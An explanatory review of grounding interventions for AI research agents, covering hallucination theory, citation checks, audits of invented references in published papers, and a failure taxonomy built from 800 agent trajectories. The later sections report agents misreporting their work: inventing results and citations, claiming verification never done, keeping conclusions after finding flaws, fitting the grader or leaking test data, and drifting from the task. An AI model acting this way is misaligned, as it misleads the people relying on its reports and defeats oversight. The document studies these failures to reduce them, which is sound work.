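# Grounding AI Research Agents: Sources, Checks and Skills Against Fabrication, Unsupported Claims and Drift

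## Research agents, their typical failures and what grounding means

A research agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out steps of research, such as searching the literature, running code, analysing data and writing. The model by itself only produces text, but tools let it fetch a web page, run a script or save a file, and then use the result in its next output. Such systems now produce anything from a single cited paragraph to a whole paper. According to *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026), one of them, The AI Scientist-v2, wrote the first fully AI-generated manuscript to pass peer review, at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

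Research agents also invent references and results, state more than their evidence supports, and wander from the question the user asked. The general remedy is grounding, which means tying each claim or action to a source, tool result or file that someone else can inspect. A grounding intervention is any change to an agent's tools, instructions, workflow or training that is meant to do this.

### The agent loop

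The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, files, memory and control flow. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

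During a run, a research agent writes notes, code, data tables and drafts into a working folder. Its closing message may be the least important product, since it may be only a notice that the work is done. The full record of a run, including its tool calls, code, data, logs and final report, is called the trajectory. Trajectories are long, averaging 92 steps in the 800 research runs that Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected for *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*.

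Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can process in one call, and the prompt grows with each tool result. When the history passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter list of items. The model may lose any detail left out of that list unless the detail is also in a file that the agent reopens.

According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the state of the work is stored, when validation runs and when the run may stop. Much of an agent's reliability therefore depends on software outside the model, so Fei and colleagues define an agent as one harness paired with one model.

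### Agents that write cited reports and agents that run experiments

A deep research agent searches the web or the literature and writes a cited report from what it finds. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell one. *SearchArt* (2026) contrasts these agents with ordinary language models, which answer mostly from what they learned in training. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the design to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short snippets, and a fetch returns the text of one page. The model writes the report from the material it has collected.

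Other agents run experiments. Fei and colleagues gave their agents the state of a scientific question, an unresolved anomaly and a closed computing environment. The agents were left to plan, search, write and run code, analyse the output, write a paper and review it. In this kind of work, agents produce much of the evidence themselves.

A reader who doubts a deep research report can open the cited page, but checking an experimental result requires the code and the logs, and a literature search will not help. Beneventano and colleagues make it a design principle that the means of checking has to match the kind of claim. They point to data-to-paper, a system that links every number in its manuscript to the line of code that produced it.

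### Fabrication, unsupported claims and drift

Fabrication is presenting a reference, data point or result that does not exist, whatever the cause. An unsupported claim is a statement that the evidence offered for it does not establish, even if it is true. Drift is a gradual departure from the original question, plan or instructions during a long run.

A single sentence can contain all three failures. Suppose a hospital manager asks a deep research agent whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments among patients over 65. (Every name and number in this example is invented.) The table traces one sentence of the finished report back to its source.

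| Stage | Content | What enters here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final report | "Text reminders cut missed appointments by 30% (Harlow 2021; Petersen 2022)." | Nothing new |
| Draft | The same sentence. Petersen 2022 appears for the first time, and no such paper exists. | Fabrication |
| Notes | "Harlow 2021: reminders cut missed appointments by 30%." | Unsupported claim |
| Search result | Query: "text reminders missed appointments". Snippet: "Missed appointments fell from 20% to 14% after the clinic began sending reminders." | Drift |
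| Source | Harlow's article covers patients of all ages at one clinic, which also extended its opening hours that month. | Nothing; the agent never opened it |

The agent drifts when it leaves the words "over 65", which its earlier searches included, out of this query. From here on, it is working on a related but different question. Yu and colleagues attribute what they call goal drifting to the growing context, in which the task becomes less prominent as observations accumulate.

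The word "cut" makes the claim unsupported because it implies that the reminders caused the fall in missed appointments. The arithmetic is correct, since a fall from 20 to 14 is 30%, but the snippet reports only that the fall came after the reminders. The unread article contains a second possible explanation, the longer opening hours. Reminders may well reduce missed appointments, but Harlow's article does not establish that they do.

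Nothing in the notes or the searches matches Petersen 2022. According to Yu and colleagues, such additions often arise when the report's required structure has a slot that the retrieved material does not fill, and the model fills it from its parameters instead. A template that requires two references per claim would be enough to cause this.

Different checks catch these errors. Looking up Petersen 2022 in a library catalogue exposes the fabrication in seconds. Harlow 2021 passes the same lookup because the article is real, and only someone who opens it will find the problem with "cut". Neither check reveals the missing age limit, which requires comparing the report with the manager's original question. A report can fail that comparison even when every sentence in it is true and well sourced.

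Agents that run experiments have their own versions of these failures. A fabricated result is a number reported for a run that never happened, and an unsupported claim is, for example, a conclusion that the method cannot support. The categories are not fully distinct. Fei and colleagues classify a methods section that describes a procedure the code never implements as an unsupported claim, although one could as easily call it fabrication. They also put overclaiming, where the experiment ran but the conclusion goes beyond what it showed, under a different heading, but by the definition above it is an unsupported claim.

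### Why models fabricate

Researchers usually call a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence a "hallucination". The best-known explanation is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), whose argument has two parts, one about training and one about scoring.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to match the statistics of a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a valid statement with a simpler task, telling valid statements from errors in a mixture that is half of each. Any language model can do the simpler task after a fashion, by classing as valid whatever it gives a probability above some threshold. They then prove that, roughly,

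error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying.

The full inequality subtracts two correction terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and when the model's probabilities are close to those of its training text. So where valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, a model that has just finished this stage will produce errors, even if its training text contained none. Models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

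References to little-known works look a lot like birthdays in this respect. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. The answers were essentially bibliographic references, with an author, a title, a university and a year. All three gave the wrong title and the wrong year.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. The *Nature* version of this argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA,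 a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

As a remedy, they propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

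Giving the model a search tool helps, but the model still has an incentive to guess, because the usual scoring rewards a guess whenever the search returns no clear answer. This is when a model invents a citation such as Petersen 2022. On this account, fabrication is not inevitable, because a system that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate.

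The argument is about guessing when a model does not know the answer, and it fits fabrication much better than unsupported claims. Fei and colleagues found that the evidence against a claim is usually in the agent's own working folder, but nothing prompts the agent to compare the claim with it. They also found that invented evidence was much rarer in the strongest systems, while unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight. Better incentives to admit ignorance may therefore do little for a model that has the relevant file and does not consult it.

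### Grounding, truth and honesty

A claim with a citation is grounded if the cited work or web page is real (citation existence) and contains what the sentence attributes to it (citation support). *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) turns citation support into a yes-or-no task for a model, which receives the sentence and the text of the cited page. The model gives a score of 1 if the page supports the facts in the sentence and 0 if they are contradicted, missing or impossible to verify. Models also judge separately whether the page is relevant at all. In practice relevance and support overlap, and the models disagreed on relevance most often when a page had the right topic but the wrong facts.

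A source may also fail to support just one detail of an otherwise accurate sentence. In an example from *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to verify citations, the claim is that a study had 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source describes 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The verifier passes the participant count, fails the country count and marks the whole claim as not attributable to the source.

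A grounded claim can still be false. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), an early guide for human raters, tells them to disregard whether the source is correct or trustworthy and to judge only whether the text represents it accurately. If Harlow miscounted the missed appointments, then "missed appointments fell from 20% to 14%" is false even though it is grounded in Harlow's article. But because grounding links each claim to its source, someone who later discovers the miscount can find every sentence that depends on it.

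A supporting citation does not show that the model used the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) points out that a model can answer from its parameters and then attach a document that happens to agree. This hardly matters to a reader who only wants to check the sentence, but it matters more to anyone trying to work out how an error arose.

*Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it only makes statements that it believes, and truthful if all or nearly all of its statements are true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses the usual definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the listener to accept as true. By this definition, the model that cited Petersen 2022 was not necessarily lying, because it may have had no belief about whether the paper exists.

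It is often impossible to find out what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can in some cases detect what a model assesses to be true from its internal workings, but in others they cannot, which leaves honesty without a definition anyone can apply. Grounding avoids this difficulty because whether a cited paper exists does not depend on what the model believed. Grounding does not replace honesty, though, since an agent could cite a sound source for every sentence and still mislead by leaving out the experiments that failed.

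### Interventions, and whether anyone carries them out

The interventions fall into six families. Access to sources gives the agent search tools, databases or full texts, so it relies less on memory. Citation checks test whether each reference exists, whether it supports the claim, or both. An evidence gate is a rule that keeps a claim out of the report until specified evidence is present. For example, *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), an automated research system, has a gate that stops it from drafting a paper when the earlier stages have produced no usable measurement. A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads for a kind of task. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) counts skills among the components of the harness. Training rewards change the model itself by reinforcing supported answers or admissions of ignorance. In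 human review, a person checks the agent's output before it is used.

Full automation removes human review. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) compares ways of dividing research between people and AI. When a researcher directs agents, the researcher remains responsible for quality control and accountable for the work. For fully automated research, the paper lists quality control as done by AI "or none" and accountability as "unclear".

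Each of these interventions has a specification and an implementation. The specification states when the intervention applies and what its steps and checks are. The implementation is the scripts, tools and agent behaviour that carry out the specification during a run.

A good specification of the instruction "verify every reference" would tell the agent to look up each reference in a bibliographic database before releasing a report, compare the authors, title and year with the record, open the work, find the passage that supports the sentence, and delete any reference that fails. An experienced editor could read this specification and find nothing to add.

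It can still fail. The harness may offer no database to search, or may drop the instruction when it compacts a long history. The agent may write "all references verified" when the trajectory contains no lookups. Or it may do the lookup, find no record of Petersen 2022, note this and keep the reference anyway. That last case is an example of the most common failure that Fei and colleagues recorded, in which the agent found a serious flaw in its own work, wrote it down and still reported the unrevised conclusion. A self-review is only more text from the same model, and nothing in those systems required the agent to revise the report in response.

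de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, calls instructing the model the weakest of controls. He requires of any true agent harness at least one control mechanism that does not depend on the model's obedience. For references, that could be an ordinary script that extracts the list, queries the database and withholds the report if an entry has no match. The agent cannot skip such a script if the harness runs it. The script would have stopped Petersen 2022. It would also have let Harlow 2021 through, so a dependable implementation of the lookup is still only a partial implementation of "verify".

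A second model that criticises the draft does not close this gap on its own. Beneventano and colleagues observe that a critic working from the text can notice that a claim looks unsupported, but it has to check the source to establish whether the source supports the claim. Without that check, the criticism improves the prose but leaves the error in place.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Audits measure failures in finished work by looking up the references in a set of papers and counting how many do not exist. Surveys of researchers report who checks references and how. This evidence can show how common a problem is, but not at which step it arose, because the notes and searches behind a published paper are usually unavailable.

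Annotated agent logs can show that, provided the annotator sees the whole trajectory. Someone who reads only the final report misses every case in which it does not match a file. A model often does the labelling. For *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a model examined the run files of each failed task. It was instructed to cite a file and field for every statement about what went wrong and to separate confirmed errors from inferred causes. Case studies follow one or a few projects in much more detail. They can show that a failure is possible and how one mistake led to the next, but not how often that happens.

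To learn whether an intervention changes anything, researchers need a controlled experiment that runs the same tasks with and without it. In an ablation, they remove one component to see what it contributed. A placebo skill, which looks like a skill but lacks the content under test, is a useful comparison in studies of skills because an agent may do better merely from receiving a longer, more orderly prompt. Inspecting skill files shows only what the instructions specify, so a file that says "verify every reference" is not evidence that any agent did so.

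Most of the larger studies depend on a judge, which is a model or agent that scores or labels another agent's work. If the judge misses invented references, the counts and comparisons based on its labels leave them out too. Researchers therefore test judges by comparing their labels with those of human experts, often using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters and corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

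## Audits and surveys: how often invented references reach print and who checks them

Looking up a title takes seconds and usually gives a clear answer, so researchers can check whether cited works exist across millions of papers. Nearly all of those papers have human authors, and nobody knows which authors used an AI system or for what. The audits therefore measure how many invented references get past everyone's checks, including the authors' own, rather than how often a research agent invents one.

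### Separating invented references from ordinary errors

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals.

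A title that matches nothing in a database may be invented, but it may also be a newspaper article, a paper in an obscure journal or a real title that the software extracted badly. Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and 95.1% matched. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and cleaned up garbled titles. Another search left 1.54% unmatched, and the researchers looked those up in Google Scholar.

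Even then they did not call any single leftover reference invented. Each year since 2020, some references had failed to match, at a fairly stable rate until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They treated that rate as ordinary error and counted only the excess over it. If, to use made-up figures, 1.0% of references had always failed to match and 1.4% fail now, they would estimate that 0.4% of references are invented but could not tell which ones.

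By August 2025 the real excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. That is about 12,700 invented references in one month, nearly two thirds of them in PubMed Central. The estimate of 146,932 for all of 2025 is partly a projection, because it assumes that the trend continued to December.

The subtraction is valid only if ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. Zhao and colleagues have some independent evidence that AI use explains the rise. arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more linguistic signs of AI writing also have more excess references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers.

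They call the estimate conservative, mainly because they checked only titles and allowed for misspellings. It may also be low because they accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so an invented reference that has spread from paper to paper counts as genuine. They also found that Google Scholar contains more and more entries known only from other papers' reference lists, so the method probably misses more invented references each year.

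### Where invented references cluster

The rise comes mainly from papers with a few invented references each, rather than from a few junk papers whose reference lists are mostly invented. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing grew by only 0.1 points. On SSRN, the share of heavily affected papers rose more, by 2.0 points, but the share of lightly affected papers still grew much faster. One would expect this pattern if authors accepted a model's suggestions and checked only some of them.

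Rates of invented references are highest in the social sciences and computer science, and higher for solo authors and small teams than for large teams. Zhao and colleagues also compared the last authors on affected papers with those on similar papers. In many fields, the last author is the senior one. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% less before 2023, and those on affected PubMed Central papers had published 27% less. By 2025 they had largely caught up. The comparison does not establish that inexperience is the cause, since newcomers may use AI more.

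Author names in the invented references are 22% less likely than those in real references to match a researcher. When they do match someone, that person has on average 69% more publications than authors in comparable real references. One would expect a language model to favour names that appeared often in its training text.

### The *Lancet* audit and GhostCite

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. The papers date from January 2023 to February 2026 and come from the open-access part of PubMed Central. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The software compared each reference that carried a PubMed identifier with the PubMed record under that number. If the two differed and a series of filters did not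 clear the reference, the software searched for it in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Topaz's group counted a reference as fabricated if it was in none of the four, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another number. The system was right about 91% of the references it classed as fabricated.

The analysis covered in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch reports that the share of papers with at least one such reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in January and early February 2026. Most affected papers had only one or two, but in a 2025 article on a technique in urological surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers checked were invented. These fitted the article's narrow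 topic, named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) audited 56,381 papers, containing 2.2 million references, from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Its software compared each cited title with the closest title it could find and scored their similarity by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. It flagged any score below 0.9, a cutoff that corresponds to a difference of a word or two in a long title.

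Sixteen assistants then spent about a month checking the 2,530 flagged references by hand. Of these, 1,301 were real and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. Of those, 603 were "ghost" references that nobody could trace, and 136 were real works cited with seriously wrong details. Counting every flagged reference as invalid would have more than tripled the total.

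Invalid references appeared in 0.89% of papers on average from 2020 to 2024 and in 1.61% in 2025. Not all of them come from AI, and human errors can spread from paper to paper just as invented references can. A 2022 security paper cites an article from another conference's 2021 proceedings, which contain no such article. Sixteen papers cite the well-known AugMix paper under the wrong title, which Xu and colleagues traced to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions.

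Xu and colleagues also checked 400 references that the software had passed, to see what it had missed, and found none invalid. This is only weak reassurance, because a clean sample of 400 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, or roughly 16,000 invalid references among 2.2 million.

### Why the counts differ

| Audit | What counts as invented | Share of references | Share of papers with at least one |
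| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | Unmatched titles in excess of the rate before ChatGPT | 0.21% to 1.91% in August 2025, depending on the repository | Up by 2 to 23 percentage points since 2020 |
| Topaz and colleagues | A reference with a PubMed identifier that is in none of four databases | 0.004% over the whole period | 0.11% over the whole period, 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Xu and colleagues | A title below 0.9 similarity that nobody could trace by hand | 0.03% over the whole period | 0.86% over the whole period |

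Some of the disagreement comes only from using different units. A paper has dozens of references, so if a tiny share of references are invented, a much larger share of papers contain one. Reports of the *Lancet* letter also mix the two. CIDRAP says the rate rose from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. But one paper in 277 is only 36 per 10,000, so 56.9 must be the number of invented references per 10,000 papers, with some papers containing several.

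The corpora differ too. AI conference papers come from people who adopted language models early, while SSRN hosts working papers in law and the social sciences, where rates are highest.

The largest difference between estimates remains even within a single archive. In the same unit, Topaz's rate for late 2025 is about 0.013% of references, while Zhao and colleagues put PubMed Central at 0.27% in August 2025, roughly 20 times as much. The most likely reason is that Topaz's audit relied on PubMed identifiers. HealthDay (2026) reports that the group excluded the 23% of references that had none. A work that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference could enter the audit only with a wrong one attached, and most were probably excluded. Practical Neurology notes that the group also estimated precision but not recall, the share of all invented references that the system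 catches. The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is not limited in this way, but it would be too high if something other than AI has made references harder to match since 2022.

The number of invented references is uncertain by more than a factor of ten, but audits using three different methods all found that it is rising fast. Topaz's group and Zhao and colleagues both found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, while the conference papers show no increase until 2025.

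### What moderators, reviewers and publishers miss

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, invented references made up 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators do not audit reference lists, so they presumably rejected the manuscripts for other faults. Because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through moderation.

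Peer review removed few of the remaining invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The highest-impact journals had fewer than others and the lowest-impact journals had more, but impact made no consistent difference across the broad middle range.

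Corrections after publication are rarer still. According to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's authors works, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers that Topaz's group identified. Other publications, including systematic reviews that inform clinical care, had already cited some of the fabricated references. arXiv has since toughened its rules. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, reports that arXiv will ban authors for a year if a paper shows clear signs of unchecked AI output, including invented references.

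### What researchers say they check

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers, recruiting them through social media and by emailing 300 authors and committee members from the same eight conferences. They received 97 responses and discarded three because the respondents said both that they often copied references without checking and that they meticulously verified every field.

Of the remaining 94 respondents, 39 (41.5%) admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 cited AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 31 said they came across invented references "often" or "very often".

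Only 30 respondents answered as reviewers. Of these, 23 did not thoroughly check references and 24 had never suspected a fake one. When respondents did find a reference suspicious, 44.4% chose either to check it privately or to ignore it, neither of which would alert the authors or editors. Most respondents (91.5%) held authors primarily responsible for accurate references, and about three quarters thought peer review did little to catch errors. Reviewers regard checking references as the authors' duty, and many authors trust the entries they have copied, so both groups have a reason to leave the checking to someone else.

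The sample is small and self-selected, and people tend to overstate their own diligence. In the same survey, 86.7% said they verify references, which is hard to reconcile with the 41.5% who paste them in unchecked. The true rate of checking is probably lower than reported. Xu and colleagues also write that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at significantly higher rates, but the user study they describe is a questionnaire about habits, which cannot establish that.

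Another survey asked 38 machine-learning researchers about AI output in general. Of these, 74% verify what AI produces when they use it for coding, but only 11% do when they use it to generate ideas. That is about 28 people against 4, if all 38 answered both questions. The figures appear in *The Evolution Stack*, a guide on the website of Research Agora, a proposed marketplace for reusable research skills. *Skills, Benchmarks, and Verification Are What AI-Assisted Research Needs*, which sets out the proposal, describes the survey as preliminary.

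The guide attributes the gap entirely to tools, since programmers have test suites and nobody has a test for ideas. This is plausible, but a survey of this size cannot rule out other explanations. For example, researchers run their code anyway and see it fail, whereas a weak idea causes few problems at first, and they may not think of judging it as verification. If the guide is right, references should be among the things researchers check most, because reference lookup tools are free and fast. The answers Xu and colleagues collected suggest that having a tool available is not enough to get references checked.

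### Which tools the errors come from

An audit of finished papers cannot identify the tool or step that produced an error. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the steep rise in 2024 came well after ChatGPT's release because it reflects the arrival of AI search and research agents, which assemble reference lists automatically. Xu and colleagues explain the jump in 2025 similarly, but both explanations are guesses from timing. Topaz's group cites the 100 to 200 days between a paper's submission and its publication, which would have put the first AI-assisted papers in PubMed Central around mid-2024. This delay cannot fully explain the timing, because the rise on arXiv also came late and preprints appear soon after submission. The group also names paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, and changes in which journals PubMed Central covers. In one surgical journal,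 the same two co-authors appeared on 11 papers with 15 fabricated references between them.

Tests of the models themselves give a better idea of where the risk is. Xu and colleagues asked 13 language models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. Half of the 331,809 references were invalid. DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 invented the smallest share, 14%, compared with 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The rate rose with the supposed publication date, from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, because the models' training data contains little or nothing about the newest papers. The invented references in the urology article, all dated 2023 or 2024, fit this pattern.

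These rates are far higher than any found in the published literature, partly because the prompts required a fixed number of references, regardless of how many real ones the model could produce. Authors also write many of their references without AI and delete some of the bad ones.

Switching on web search made no consistent difference in this test, but that result deserves little weight. Xu and colleagues reached the models through an outside service, and they warn that its search setting may not have activated the vendors' own search tools. The models are also more than a year old. The same doubt applies to another test in the study, in which the 13 models sorted 100 references into valid and invalid with search switched on. They got only 38% right on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

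Tay examined 100 references from academic search tools that always run a search, such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind, and concluded that these tools almost never invent references. They retrieve real papers and use ordinary code, not the model, to verify each citation. The remaining errors are small mistakes in bibliographic details and real papers cited for claims they do not support.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

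None of the three audits would flag the citation of Harlow 2021 in the earlier example, because the article is real, even though it did not show what the report said it did. Zhao and colleagues did not try to count such errors, but they believe they are more common than invented titles.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in reports written by four commercial deep research agents. The team at the bank JPMorganChase had the agents write investment reports on large US companies, following templates taken from the reports of two professional research firms. GPT-5 split each report into about 19 to 30 individual claims. GPT-4.1 then read the web page cited for each claim and judged whether it supported the claim. If the software could not extract the page, GPT-4o searched for the source instead.

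In the table, the first figure in each cell is for reports on Firm A's template and the second for reports on Firm B's.

| Agent | Supported by the cited source | Absent from the cited source | Could not be checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 86.0% / 83.0% | 11.2% / 10.8% | 2.9% / 6.1% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% / 81.0% | 18.5% / 17.2% | 5.9% / 1.7% |
| Gemini | 69.6% / 45.0% | 17.3% / 11.7% | 13.1% / 43.3% |
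| Grok | 53.2% / 40.6% | 34.1% / 45.7% | 12.7% / 13.7% |

For OpenAI, Perplexity and Gemini, the cited source did not contain the claim in 10% to 20% of cases, or roughly three to five claims per report. Grok did much worse. Haque and colleagues call these claims hallucinations, but most are better described as unsupported claims. In most cases, claims with a number failed more often than claims without one.

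On both templates, about a fifth of the Gemini claims that the models could check lacked support. Gemini's apparent error rate fell to 11.7% on the second template because the links for 43.3% of its claims were too generic, changeable or inaccessible to check. An agent can lower this rate by citing a company's home page instead of a particular document, but that doesn't help the reader.

The agents date from 2025, so current ones may be more accurate. The percentages also depend on the models that did the checking. Haque and colleagues had eight finance experts grade some of the reports and chose GPT-5 as their judge of quality because it agreed with the experts most often. But they compared it with the experts on qualities such as coherence and analytical depth, not on whether a cited page supports a claim.

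## What annotated agent logs show about where research goes wrong

Several research groups have labelled the failures in hundreds of agent trajectories to find the step at which research goes wrong. When agents run experiments, few of these failures involve references.

### From logs to a taxonomy

A failure taxonomy is a list of named failures, defined clearly enough that two people who read the same log will usually choose the same labels. Researchers often build one with grounded theory, a social science method unrelated to grounding in the sense used here. The annotators start without a checklist. They read complete logs, write down every failure they see, group similar ones and split any group that mixes different things. They stop when they no longer find new kinds of failure in new logs.

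Fei and colleagues published the AutoResearch Failure Taxonomy in August 2026. To develop it, three experts independently labelled the same 50 trajectories, discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions. After five rounds, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85.

An agent running Claude Opus 5 judged the 800 trajectories, because labelling them all by hand would have cost too much. Its labels matched the experts' fairly well (a kappa of 0.75). The judge could open each run's code, data and logs and repeat calculations that needed little compute. In a first pass, it had no list of patterns and reported any defects it could tie to a line number, a file or an exact value. In a second pass, it gave each defect at most one label from the taxonomy. The taxonomy's patterns came partly from the first pass, so to some extent they reflect what one Claude model tends to detect.

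### The AutoResearch Failure Taxonomy

The 100 tasks cover seven scientific fields. For each of 70 tasks, a language model drew an open question from a recent paper and left out the paper's methods and results. Agents could search the web on these tasks but not on the other 30, which set a numerical target, such as a published record to beat. Each agent had one attempt at each task and about four hours to finish.

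Six of the eight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code harness: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5-mini, the oldest of the eight (August 2025), ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Google's Gemini CLI.

The taxonomy classifies 45 failure patterns by the research stage at which they appear and by their root cause. The table lists each pattern with the percentage of the 800 trajectories in which the judge found it.

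| Stage | Grounding and faithfulness | Cognitive depth and adaptability | Integrity and alignment | Engineering robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideation | Experiment does not test the hypothesis 52.5 | Stuck in one framing 23.0; repeats known findings 1.9 | Wrong metric 68.1; unfalsifiable hypothesis 44.6 | Infeasible plan 9.9 |
| Retrieval | Retrieved knowledge not used 33.9; invented or untraceable evidence 26.4; source does not support the claim 19.0 | Shallow search 54.9; too much irrelevant material 1.1 | None | Unchecked data or units 22.4 |
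| Execution | Code differs from the stated method 72.1 | Stops too early 16.1; tunes minor settings 12.0 | Circular validation 69.0; fits the grader or leaks test data 10.1 | Code or numerical faults 25.8; mishandles its environment 12.0; misdiagnoses a system error 6.4 |
| Analysis | Conclusion the method cannot support 77.5; artefact reported as a finding 52.4; invented results 15.6 | Missing baseline or ablation 46.8 | Counterevidence noted but ignored 60.8; misused statistics 51.9; confirmation bias 32.2 | None |
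| Writing | Claim with no run behind it 60.5; invented method or citation 39.0 | None | Overclaiming 78.1; omitted limitations 62.2 | None |
| Review | Invents a flaw 0.4 | Finds a flaw but leaves it 82.5; misses a fatal flaw 62.8; superficial review 39.9; no adversarial view 38.2 | Games the review score 0.1 | None |
| Across stages | Right for the wrong reason 43.8 | Accepts outputs uncritically 39.4; persists with a failed approach 20.2 | Reasons backward from the conclusion 39.2; goal drift 7.8; polished but empty 7.8 | Broken deliverables 25.1; small error compounds 23.8 |

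A hit means the judge established one pattern in one trajectory. There were 12,712 hits, about 16 per trajectory. Integrity and alignment accounts for 33.5% of them, grounding and faithfulness for 31.0%, cognitive depth and adaptability for 27.6%, and engineering robustness, which includes crashes and broken files, for only 7.9%.

The three larger causes are less clearly separated. An agent behaves in much the same way when it ignores counterevidence it noticed during analysis as when it ignores a serious flaw it found during its final review, but the first counts as an integrity failure and the second as a depth failure.

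The most common pattern is that the agent finds a flaw and doesn't fix it, which happened in 660 of the 800 trajectories. Fei and colleagues classify a closely related case as ignored counterevidence. In that case, an agent compared models that forecast the energy a building needs for heating and cooling, and reported that a simple model's error was 22.4% lower than a neural network's. But the network had barely trained, and its forecasts were hardly better than always predicting the average. In its own review, the agent called this baseline "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "uninterpretable". Retraining the network or adding a simpler baseline would have taken little work, but the agent did neither and still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

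Invented results are rarer, and some start with a real obstacle. MiniMax-M3 was pooling animal feeding trials for a meta-analysis when its page-reading tool reported that one paper's numbers were in images the tool could not read. The agent then filled in the missing averages from assumed baseline weights and reported pooled effects with confidence intervals and a p-value.

Drift in the strict sense is rarer still. The judge found it in 62 trajectories, 21 of them from Qwen3.7-Max, and found that most misdirected runs were misdirected from the start. For example, one task required Claude Sonnet 5 to report a prediction error, but it measured differences in technology adoption between small and medium-sized firms and never made a prediction.

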